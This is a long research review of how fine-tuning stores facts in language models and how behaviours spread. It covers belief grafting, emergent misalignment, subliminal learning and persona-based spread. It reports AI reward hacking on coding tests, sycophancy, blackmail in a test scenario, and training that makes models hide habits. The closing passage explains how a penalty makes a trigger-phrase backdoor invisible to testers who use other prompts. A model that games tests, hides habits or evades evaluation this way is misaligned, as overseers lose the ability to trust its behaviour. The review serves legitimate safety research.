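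Swapping the attention output matrix and the MLPs recovered nearly as much as swapping all of attention and the MLPs, and swapping them in only the last quarter of the layers recovered most of this. Leaving the output matrix out of the swap cut top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that where an attention head reads from is separable from what it writes, and here fine-tuning on the specific facts seems to have mattered mainly for what the heads write. The heads of a model that had learned only the form of the task already read from the right places.

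A stricter test started from the original model, which had been trained on neither the task nor the facts. The researchers replaced its attention at the actor's name and the last token with attention from a model trained on other films. They replaced its output matrices and MLPs only at the last token, using those from the model trained on the facts. The resulting model reached 63% for Gemma and 34% for Llama.

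Models seem to learn most new facts in their MLPs when training can change only one kind of component. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained models on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Training only attention taught the model 1% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.1% for training only the MLPs and 94.6% for training everything. The attention-only model also forgot less, answering 93% of held-out questions about facts it had known before, compared with 78% for the other two.

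The 94.1% result shows that MLPs can hold the facts when nothing else can change, which is consistent with the output matrix being important in Gemma and Llama. In an ordinary training run, the MLPs may learn to depend on simultaneous changes in the output matrix, so removing those changes afterwards would hurt performance. Feng and colleagues also found that late attention heads at the last token held some of the new information.

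The vector at the last token also determines whether the model retrieves a fact at all. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained Pythia-410M on plain statements of facts about countries. The model could complete the statements but got 0% right when the prompt was formatted as a list. Replacing the list prompt's last-token vector with the one from the matching statement, at any of layers 1 to 5, raised accuracy to about 95%. Making the same replacement at the country's name left accuracy at 0%.

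The list prompt lacked a signal to retrieve the missing fact, and the rest of the network supplied the fact itself. In a control, a last-position vector from a statement about a *different* fact worked almost as well as one from a statement about the missing fact, with 93% to 96% correct. Without this control, the result would have looked like clear evidence that the last position stores the fact.

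### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 that undermined researchers' hope that finding a fact in a language model would show where to edit it. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information held in an earlier or later layer. In their view, patching shows where the model carries a fact during a forward pass, not where best to intervene. A successful edit is therefore no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

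The OLMo results fit this, and they also show that testing only whether the model states the new fact would miss the effect of layer choice. Training only the early layers and training only the late layers both gave a perfect score on the facts themselves, but the results for implications differed. The average rank for First-hop implications was 0.10 with early training and 6.50 with late training, and the pattern was nearly reversed for Second-hop implications.

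Feng and colleagues conclude that editors should change a fact at every point in the network. This is sensible, since an editor usually can't know which questions will come up later. However, they did not test the suggestion with editing methods, and one of their own results is a reason to doubt it: training every layer worked less well on the Second-hop implications than training the last eight. Editors may need to make sure that the late layers learn the fact, instead of just allowing them to change.

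Enrichment and recall give another reason to edit in more than one place. If either route can sometimes supply an answer by itself, editing only one may leave the old answer available through the other. Whether this happens probably varies between models, as the strength of the routes did.

### Moving beliefs between checkpoints

The graft in the "dax" experiment moved one model's ability to use facts into a model with different facts. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse. They taught beliefs to one checkpoint of a model and moved them into a later checkpoint, whose other weights had since changed.

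Their reason was practical. Researchers usually implant beliefs by training a finished assistant on synthetic documents, which damages it in other ways. Training on the documents before the model becomes an assistant should be cleaner, but every experiment would then require repeating all of the assistant training. Nutter and colleagues instead fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on the documents and added the weight change Δ to the existing assistant:

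θ_graft = θ_assistant + αΔ

The strength α was normally 1. The method works only if the changes from the documents and the changes from assistant training mostly do not interfere with each other.

They tested it on Qwen3-14B with five false facts. Direct training implanted the facts more strongly than the graft did, so the table also includes an earlier point in the direct run, when belief in the facts was about as strong as with the graft.

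| Model | Belief in the false facts | Strength of preferences | Separation of real and made-up things | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched assistant | 9.8 | 65.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| Assistant trained directly | 92.8 | 30.6 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 33.1 | 60.3 | 66.3 |

Capability is an average over tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use. The graft lowered it by less than one point, while direct training lowered it by 15. The fourth column measures how much more readily the model calls real things real than it calls invented things real. Direct training on documents that describe invented companies tends to shrink this difference. In related experiments on Qwen, the directly trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real on average, compared with 25% for the grafted models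 and 1% for the untouched assistant.

Behaviours were harder to transfer than facts. The researchers used documents that describe an AI with one of four hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare or promoting itself. Llama 3.3 70B scored 27 out of 100 for showing the habit before training, 75 after direct training and only 43 with the graft. Further training on conversations, designed to make the model hide the habit, almost closed the gap between direct training and the graft.

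Grafting also reduced the loss of capability by much less in these experiments. Qwen lost 3.4 points with the graft and 5.9 with direct training, while Llama lost about 6 either way. After the training in concealment, the grafted Qwen models lost slightly more than the directly trained ones, at 10.8 points compared with 9.1.

An adapter's effect depends on the checkpoint it was trained on. The researchers trained adapters at several stages of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and added each one to the model's other stages. An adapter trained before any assistant training left the final assistant's preferences as strong as before. Adapters trained at later stages reduced the strength of those preferences from 61 to between 32 and 44.

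A graft is still not equivalent to teaching the material early. The researchers ran the full process once, training Qwen on documents about animal welfare and then giving it a modest amount of assistant training. The resulting model scored 46 for the habit, compared with 72 for the graft and 29 for a control model. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 92%, the graft 65%, and the directly trained model 3%.

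The difference was larger in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on documents about an AI constitution. The version that received these documents early and then went through all later training still chose blackmail in 32.5% of runs of a test scenario, compared with 45% for the control. The graft reduced this to 0.2%. Nutter and colleagues explain that later training erodes the effect of the documents, and that the graft avoids this because it is added at the end. The graft is therefore an effective way to change a finished model, but a poor guide to how much of an early intervention would survive later training, which is one of the things a developer would want to learn from it.

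Emergent misalignment transferred only when the researchers scaled the graft above normal strength. They trained adapters on the pre-trained Qwen checkpoint, using conversations that contained bad medical or risky financial advice, and grafted them onto the assistant. At normal strength, 0.13% of the assistant's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned with the medical adapter and 0% with the financial one, compared with 15% and 17% when the assistant was trained directly on the same data. Scaling up the graft raised the rates to 15.8% for medical advice (α = 3) and 12.2% for financial advice (α = 2.5), with mostly coherent answers. Longer training made the adapter larger but still produced no misalignment at normal strength.

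They conclude that emergent misalignment does not depend on assistant training, because the pre-trained model already has what it needs to generalise this way. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, that a model can *learn* the harmful update before it becomes an assistant. Every test added the update to the assistant's weights, so assistant training may still help turn the update into misaligned answers. Tripling the update can also produce effects that it would not have at its trained size, so the scaled-up graft may not work quite like direct training.

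## Theory and small models: why training finds the general solution

Weight swaps can show where a fine-tuned model stores a new fact, but not why training stores it in a form the model can use to answer other questions. A model that only memorised every training sentence would fit the training data just as well. Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it is still contested and open why training on narrow data generalises so broadly. Proofs exist only for very simple models, but they give at least one precise reason to expect generalisation.

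### True and false inferences from the same training

In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on facts about 100 invented people, split into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training data stated the fact for all 20 people in each group but the implication for only four. They then tested the models on the implication for the other 16.

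The models already knew from pre-training which languages go with which cities. The other four datasets used arbitrary links. One paired each city with the wrong language. The others paired countries of birth with programming languages (for example, everyone born in Brazil might code in Assembly), professions with disliked colours, and sports with types of music.

The table gives the average position of the right answer among ten candidates (five facts and five implications), counting from 0.

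| Model | City to language | City to wrong language | Country to programming language | Profession to colour | Sport to music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

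Guessing among all ten candidates would average 4.5. A model that has learned only that the answer is a programming language would guess among five candidates and average 2.0. Against this fairer baseline, 17 of the 20 results for arbitrary links are better than guessing, a few only narrowly. Qwen failed on two of the four arbitrary links. The researchers also tried six learning rates and reported the best test result for each model and dataset, which makes all of these scores look slightly better than they should. Still, four examples per group were clearly enough for Gemma and OLMo to predict that other people born in Brazil code in Assembly.

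A second test used real people and randomly paired their birthplaces with sports. With ten pairs this time, guessing among the sports would average 4.5. The five models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's result varied too much between runs to be informative.

Huang and colleagues conclude that one mechanism produces both correct inferences and hallucinations, but the scores alone don't establish this. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, OLMo inferred languages from cities perfectly without any worked examples, so the real link between city and language may not depend on the four examples. "Hallucination" also seems a little harsh, because the training data contained no exceptions to the arbitrary links, and a person might well draw the same conclusion from it. Either way, there is a practical risk that if two attributes happen to coincide in a small fine-tuning set, the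 model may learn to associate them.

### A model with one layer

To find out why training produces these associations, Huang and colleagues analysed a model with a single attention head and no MLP. Each input has three tokens: a person, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and an end marker. If the head gives the person and the relation equal attention, its score for an answer a is

score(a) = W(a, person) + W(a, relation)

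where W is a large table of associations between answers and input tokens.

In a real attention head, W is the product of two matrices. The value matrix turns each input token into a vector, and the output matrix turns the result into scores. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix to simplify the algebra. This seems harmless because the merged matrix can represent the same functions, as long as the vectors are long enough.

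The researchers trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, giving the implication for only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices got the implications right for the other 60 people.

The merged version fails because its matrix has a separate number linking each person to each language. Suppose the training data include the fact that Raul lives in Paris but not which language he speaks. No language is ever the right answer to a training question about Raul, so training treats all of his language numbers the same and nothing favours French. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a symmetrical starting point, the merged version cannot do better than guessing among the languages, however long it trains.

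With separate matrices, each person and each answer has its own vector, and the score depends on how well the two line up. Suppose Alice, like Raul, lives in Paris, and the training data include the fact that she speaks French. Training on where they live pulls both their vectors towards the vector for Paris. Training on Alice's language pulls the vector for French towards hers. Since Raul's vector now points in a similar direction to Alice's, the score for French rises for Raul too.

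The researchers also computed the ideal weights for a smaller version with three groups and found that three dimensions were enough. The people's vectors lay in a plane, and the vectors for the two relations were perpendicular to it, pointing in opposite directions. Adding a person's vector to the one for "speaks" gave a vector whose cosine similarity to the one for the correct language was above 0.9.

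### Why separate matrices favour the general solution

The proof turns this picture into a statement about which solution gradient descent tends towards. Once a model fits its training data, larger weights can still lower the loss, so training keeps increasing them. According to earlier theory, they grow in the direction of the smallest weights that score every right answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin.

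"Smallest" refers to the numbers that training actually adjusts. For the merged matrix, it means the smallest sum of squared entries. For separate matrices, it means the smallest total of squares across both. For a given product W, half of the smallest possible total is the nuclear norm of W:

‖W‖* = min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), over all W_O and W_V with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. (The paper's main text squares the left-hand side, but the proof in its appendix doesn't. The same W is smallest either way.)

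A sum of squares treats each entry separately, so minimising it sets to zero any entry that the training data don't constrain. The nuclear norm depends on how the entries relate to one another, and it tends to be small when a few directions account for the whole matrix.

The smallest possible illustration, which simplifies the paper's setting, has two answers as rows (Paris and French) and two people as columns (Alice and Raul). A 1 means that the training data state the association, and x is the missing entry for whether Raul speaks French:

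[[1, 1], [1, x]]

For a two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here that gives

‖W‖* = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

| x | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 2.50 |

The sum of squares is lowest at x = 0, where Raul has no link to French. The nuclear norm is lowest at x = 1, where Raul's column matches Alice's and one direction describes the whole matrix. So a method that minimises the nuclear norm fills in the missing entry by copying the pattern from Alice.

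The full theorem covers the relations and the wrong answers too. Let m_train be the number of people in each group whose implication is in the training data, and m_test the number whose implication is missing. With separate matrices, the right implication beats every wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

With the merged matrix, the correct implication's margin over the others is exactly 0. Without merging, the guaranteed margin for the small model, with one training person and three test people in each group, is 0.58. With four training people and 16 test people per group, as in the language-model experiment, it would be 0.5. Even one training example per group gives a positive margin, which fits how few examples the language models needed. The theorem does not depend on whether the link is true in the real world, so it applies equally to French speakers in Paris and Assembly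 programmers in Brazil.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem covers a very simple model with linear attention, a separate input for every name and no knowledge from pre-training. The guarantee for separate matrices also assumes fixed attention, and it shows only that training heads towards a candidate for the smallest solution. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training reaches the smallest solution itself, as theorists have proved for problems with two classes.

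The result also describes the limit of infinite training. Fine-tuning usually starts from large pre-trained weights and stops after a few passes through the data, so the preference for a small nuclear norm may have little effect. If it does have an effect, it should apply to the change in the weights rather than to the weights themselves. LoRA learns this change as a product of two matrices, which makes it a natural way to test the theory, but the paper's language-model experiments don't examine this.

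The lack of an MLP is another limitation, because a real model learned almost no new facts when fine-tuning could change only attention. An MLP also multiplies matrices together, but it applies a non-linear function between them, which the proof doesn't cover.

More importantly, the small model associates Raul with French directly, without first retrieving Paris, so one layer is enough. OLMo, by contrast, seems to retrieve the city in its earlier layers and the language in its later ones. The theorem also applies to training on all the data at once, so it can't explain why Feng and colleagues got much better generalisation when the facts came before their implications. It is best read as showing that gradient descent can favour a general solution without prior knowledge. In a real language model, pre-training probably accounts for much of the generalisation.

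### General misalignment as the easier solution

A similar argument may explain why harmful fine-tuning spreads. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 follow-up by Soligo and colleagues to their work on misalignment directions showed that the general solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

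In this kind of comparison, an efficient solution normally means one that achieves a low training loss with a small change to the weights, and a stable solution means one whose loss stays low when the weights are slightly disturbed. This efficiency resembles the preference for small weights in the one-layer model. A general solution could be efficient because the pre-trained model already has something like a reckless persona, which fine-tuning only needs to strengthen. The narrow solution needs the same harmful behaviour plus a condition that limits it to medicine.

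Two results fit this explanation. Blocking a few persona features lets a model learn the bad advice with much less spread to other behaviour, so narrow solutions exist, but training tends not to find them unaided. Among Drake and Eberstadt's adapters trained on insecure code, the smallest, which had the least room for a separate skill, produced the most misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for narrow solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better broad alignment than the other. The largest such difference shrank as they added more test questions, so most of it was probably noise. They accept that the runs may all have ended in the same solution, or in different ones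 that are all broadly misaligned. The search therefore shows that changing the schedule isn't an easy way to find a narrow solution, but it doesn't show that none is nearby.

If the general solution is easy to learn because the model already has a suitable concept, misalignment should spread less when the model's existing knowledge is poor. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found this pattern in an artificial dataset with six tasks in five domains. The better an aligned model had learned a task, the further misalignment spread to other domains after harmful fine-tuning on that task in one domain. However, the dataset has only six tasks, and the pattern could also arise because poorly learned tasks are harder to corrupt.

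Ease of learning can't fully explain why training finds the general solution, though. Li and colleagues complain that studies of emergent misalignment, including this one, use varied data and training methods and lack a unifying principle. Their own results show that reformatting the same advice as code greatly reduces the spread of misalignment. An account based on efficiency would have to explain why training favours the general solution less when only the format changes. Perhaps code makes the condition easier to learn because it is so easy to tell apart from ordinary conversation, but nobody seems to have measured this.

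### A student that starts from its teacher's weights

Subliminal learning is a stranger case, because a student model picks up a teacher model's preference for cats by training on numbers that seem unrelated to cats. Nief and colleagues quote one student's reply as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The teacher's trait usually comes from an instruction that the student never sees, and researchers remove every teacher reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.

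Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, also proved a theorem about it. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀ and that the teacher has moved a small distance Δ_T away from them. The student takes one step of gradient descent to match the teacher's output on some input. With squared error as the loss, the derivation takes three lines. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on that input changes with each weight. Then:

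teacher's output − student's output ≈ J Δ_T

student's step: Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate. The last line can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, for any input. If the teacher took a small gradient step that increased its preference for cats, a small enough step by the student will also increase the student's preference for cats, or at worst leave it roughly unchanged.

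A toy example with two weights shows how this works. Suppose a model's liking for cats equals w₁ and its output on number prompts equals w₁ + w₂. The teacher raises w₁ by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. The student is trained only to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05, which also raises the student's liking for cats by 0.05. If the student's number output were instead w₂ − w₁, gradient descent would raise it by 0.1 by lowering w₁ by 0.05 and raising w₂ by 0.05, and the student's liking for cats would fall.

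*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) describes the clearest experimental version, which uses a small image classifier with ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra, unused outputs. A teacher network learns to classify digits, and its extra outputs change only because they share earlier layers with the digit outputs. A student network starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never trains on a digit or a label, yet afterwards it classifies digits far better than chance.

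*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* derives two further predictions for this set-up, and experiments confirmed both. Adding more extra outputs should help, because they reflect more of the change in the shared layers. Random noise should work better than structured images, because it activates the shared layers more evenly.

### The limits of the theorem

The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as a local result that does not guarantee later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. A larger move by the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but may reduce the share of the teacher's change that the student can recover. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested the digit experiment over whole training runs and found that the alignment lasts.

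The theorem also fits the cat experiment less well than it seems to. The teacher usually has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, so Δ_T is zero. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Blank and colleagues that helps explain this case. They showed that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student acquires the trait by learning a similar vector. This agrees with the constant-vector hypothesis and with the finding by Nief and colleagues that one direction in an adapter accounts for most of the effect when the rank is below 64.

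The theorem gives the sign of the effect but not its size, which varies widely in language models. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the students mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, the rate was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect also depended on the system prompt, and the rank-32 students mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when it was empty at test time.

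Subliminal learning has been called a LoRA artefact because it disappeared under full fine-tuning. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found it under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The theorem on subliminal learning applies to any set of trainable weights, so LoRA shouldn't be necessary in principle, though it may still make the effect much stronger in some models.

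### Transfer through weights and through meaning

Subliminal learning looks like transfer through weights, since the numbers seem to mean "cats" only to a model with the right internal quirks. Most of the other experiments involve transfer through meaning. A person could also see what was wrong with the insecure code or the bad medical advice, and many different models learn from the same dataset.

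Giving the data to a different model, or rewriting it while keeping its content, should distinguish these routes, because transfer through meaning should survive both changes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the replies destroys the subliminal signal. The paper suggests treating the teacher as essentially a random network, whose arbitrary structure links a preference to slight changes in the numbers it generates. Only a student with the same structure can recover the preference from those changes.

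Tang and colleagues tested changing the model much more thoroughly. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, then counted how many students had a stronger preference for that animal than any control student. The last column gives the median gain among those students only, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability of the animal |
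| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different pre-training data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same pre-training data | 48% | 3.4 points |
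| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

"Initial weights" means the random weights before pre-training. The theorem applies only when the weights match at the start of fine-tuning, so it covers only the two rows for the same model. Transfer is by far the strongest in those rows, as expected. But every other row also shows more transfer than chance, so shared weights make subliminal learning much stronger but aren't necessary for it.

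Some of the signal that crosses between models may lie simply in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that preserved only the teacher's number frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. This conflicts with the earlier finding that shuffling destroys the signal, although that finding came from larger models trained as assistants. Number frequencies could carry a little meaning if separately trained models learn some of the same loose associations between words and numbers.

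Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering. The filters may have missed hints of the preferences, so the transfer probably happened at least partly through the text's meaning.

The distinction also matters for emergent misalignment, because language models wrote many of the harmful datasets. A model trained on them might pick up something from the weights of the model that wrote them, as well as from the bad advice. To avoid this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer website. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so the effect doesn't need a teacher model. Training on the most upvoted answers also caused some, though less, which suggests that part of the effect came from fine-tuning itself rather than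 from anything bad in the answers.

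## Comparisons across many models: the training prompt and the pre-training checkpoint

Most mechanistic studies examined a few models, each fine-tuned from one checkpoint with one form of prompt. The checkpoint and the prompt could each affect how far a behaviour spreads. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this, one by changing the system prompt during fine-tuning and the other by starting the same fine-tuning from different points in pre-training.

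### A habit that escaped its prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, which had an optional "Nerdy" personality set by a system prompt describing a playful mentor. During reinforcement learning, the reward for this personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

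Goblin mentions can rise by a similar proportion in two contexts and still be much more common in one of them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. So the habit spread beyond its original context but remained concentrated there. OpenAI thinks later training can help such a habit spread, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

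Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions. (This is not the Zhao group that taught Gemini facts from Wikipedia.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users about arithmetic, and reward hacking (writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, 120 in all. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", personas such as an angel and an amnesiac, and a string of gibberish.

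They hypothesise that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had linked the default persona to a direction in activation space. If the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning should change the default as well, and the new behaviour should spread to other prompts. The behaviour should stay limited to the training prompt if that prompt evokes a more distant persona.

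A small experiment motivated this idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. A system prompt telling it to refuse them cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. When a prompt told the original model to accept everything, it accepted only 76.1% of harmful requests.

### Narrowness and distance from the default

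Let B(t; s) be how often a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour when tested under prompt t. The narrowness of the training is then

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − mean of B(t; s) over the other test prompts t

The mean leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. For example, Qwen models trained to mention goblins under three of the persona prompts did so in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others, so their narrowness was about 63 points. A score near zero means that the behaviour spread to the other prompts, provided that the model learned it.

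To measure how far a prompt is from the default, Zhao and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 web texts before fine-tuning. They averaged its activations at the last input token, once with the prompt and once with no system prompt. Let μ_ℓ(s) be this average at layer ℓ, with s₀ standing for the default. The persona distance is

d(s, s₀) = mean over middle layers ℓ of [1 − cos(μ_ℓ(s), μ_ℓ(s₀))]

Training under more distant prompts produced narrower behaviour. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank correlations, which give less weight to extreme values, were 0.60 and 0.47. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness, which is substantial for a measurement made before any training. The researchers present distance as a way to rank prompts, because the strength of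 the relationship varies between behaviours and distance doesn't predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

The same 15 prompts are used for every behaviour, so the 120 models provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would. It is also unclear whether the distance measures a persona, because a string of gibberish changes the activations at the last token, as an angel prompt does, without describing a character. A simpler explanation would be that a model more easily learns to restrict a behaviour to a prompt when the prompt has a large effect on its activations.

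### Which tokens carry the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the token positions that the behaviour depends on. A chat prompt starts with the system prompt and ends with an assistant header, a few fixed tokens that mark where the reply begins. The researchers ran each fine-tuned Qwen model under its training prompt and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either at the opening tokens, which include the system prompt, or at the header.

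In models where the goblin habit was narrow, patching the system prompt's tokens substantially reduced it, while patching the header did little. The reverse was true of the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose habit spread widely. For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models, but the system prompt's tokens mattered more as the behaviour got narrower. Patching had the largest effects in the middle layers, roughly 11 to 19 of 36. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the header at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46%, while patching it at early or late layers left reward hacking intact.

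This suggests that some behaviour stays narrow because the fine-tuned weights produce the crucial signal while processing the words of one system prompt, so the signal is absent without those words. A signal produced at the header can appear in any conversation. This explanation fits the subliminal learning results of Nief and colleagues, who traced a student's preference to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

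The behaviour may have started outside the header, because attention heads have already brought information to the header from the system prompt and the question. Most of the reward hacking also remained after the layer-16 patch, so no single layer at the header accounts for the behaviour.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

To test whether closeness to the default causes behaviour to spread, Zhao and colleagues trained models in two stages. In the first set of experiments, they taught a behaviour with no system prompt and then taught the same or another behaviour under a persona prompt. The first stage made the behaviour taught in the second stage spread more in every combination. Narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points when both stages taught goblin mentions, and from 51.0 to 5.8 when both taught reward hacking.

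Those two results are less impressive than they look, because the first stage had already taught the behaviour across prompts. After the first stage alone, models hacked 64.5% of the time under the other prompts, and the second stage raised this only to 71.0%. Pairs that train a different behaviour in each stage avoid this problem. For example, training on the goblin data first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though that data did not teach sycophancy.

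In a second set of experiments, the researchers first trained the model, under a persona prompt, to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would have without the prompt. This stage taught no target behaviour, but it brought the prompt closer to the default, and later training under the prompt spread more in all nine cases. The table shows the results for a "playful mentor" prompt, along with controls that matched responses to other personas. The last row is a control that involved neither the playful prompt nor the default.

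| First-stage training | Distance of playful prompt from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
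| Echo matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Reward hacking fits the hypothesis best, because its narrowness disappeared when the distance fell to nearly zero and rose in the unrelated control. Sycophancy became 9 points less narrow even in that control, so some of its change probably comes from extra training of any kind. Goblin mentions stayed narrow after the distance had fallen by 94%. Closeness to the default seems to help behaviour spread, but something else kept most of the goblin mentions from spreading.

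### Holding the default still

If behaviour spreads through a shared default, preventing the default from changing should contain it. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L_task + mean over x of KL(f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f(· | s₀, x))

Here L_task is the usual loss under the training prompt, f₀ is the original model, f is the model being trained, and KL measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. The penalty applies only when there is no system prompt.

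Without the penalty, Qwen trained on goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the penalty, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%. Mentions also fell under prompts that the penalty never covered, such as one for a noir detective, as one would expect if those prompts share something with the default. But this could also be explained without a hierarchy of personas, because the penalty gives the model examples of when *not* to mention goblins, and it could learn from them to do so only under the training prompt.

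They also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems but could get full reward by defining its own empty test function. The table gives the range over four test prompts, one of which told the model not to hack.

| Training | Reward hacking | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
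| With a penalty for change under the training prompt | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With a training prompt that permits hacking | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| With a penalty for change under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

The default-prompt penalty removed almost all reward hacking and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The drop in hacking is the firmer result, because the accuracy differences are only a few points and each method had three training runs. Surprisingly, hacking also vanished under the training prompt, where the penalty had left the behaviour intact in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a trick the model happens to try, and that the penalty makes it try such tricks less often. If so, the penalty stopped the model from learning to hack, and the experiment provides little evidence about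 how learned behaviour spreads.

### When narrow behaviour returns

The same penalty can make a backdoor more precise. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with the system prompt "The session number is 849172." Without the penalty, 57.1% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when it was given this prompt, and 48.8% when it was given others. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. Someone who tested both models only with other prompts would think the one trained with the penalty was much safer.

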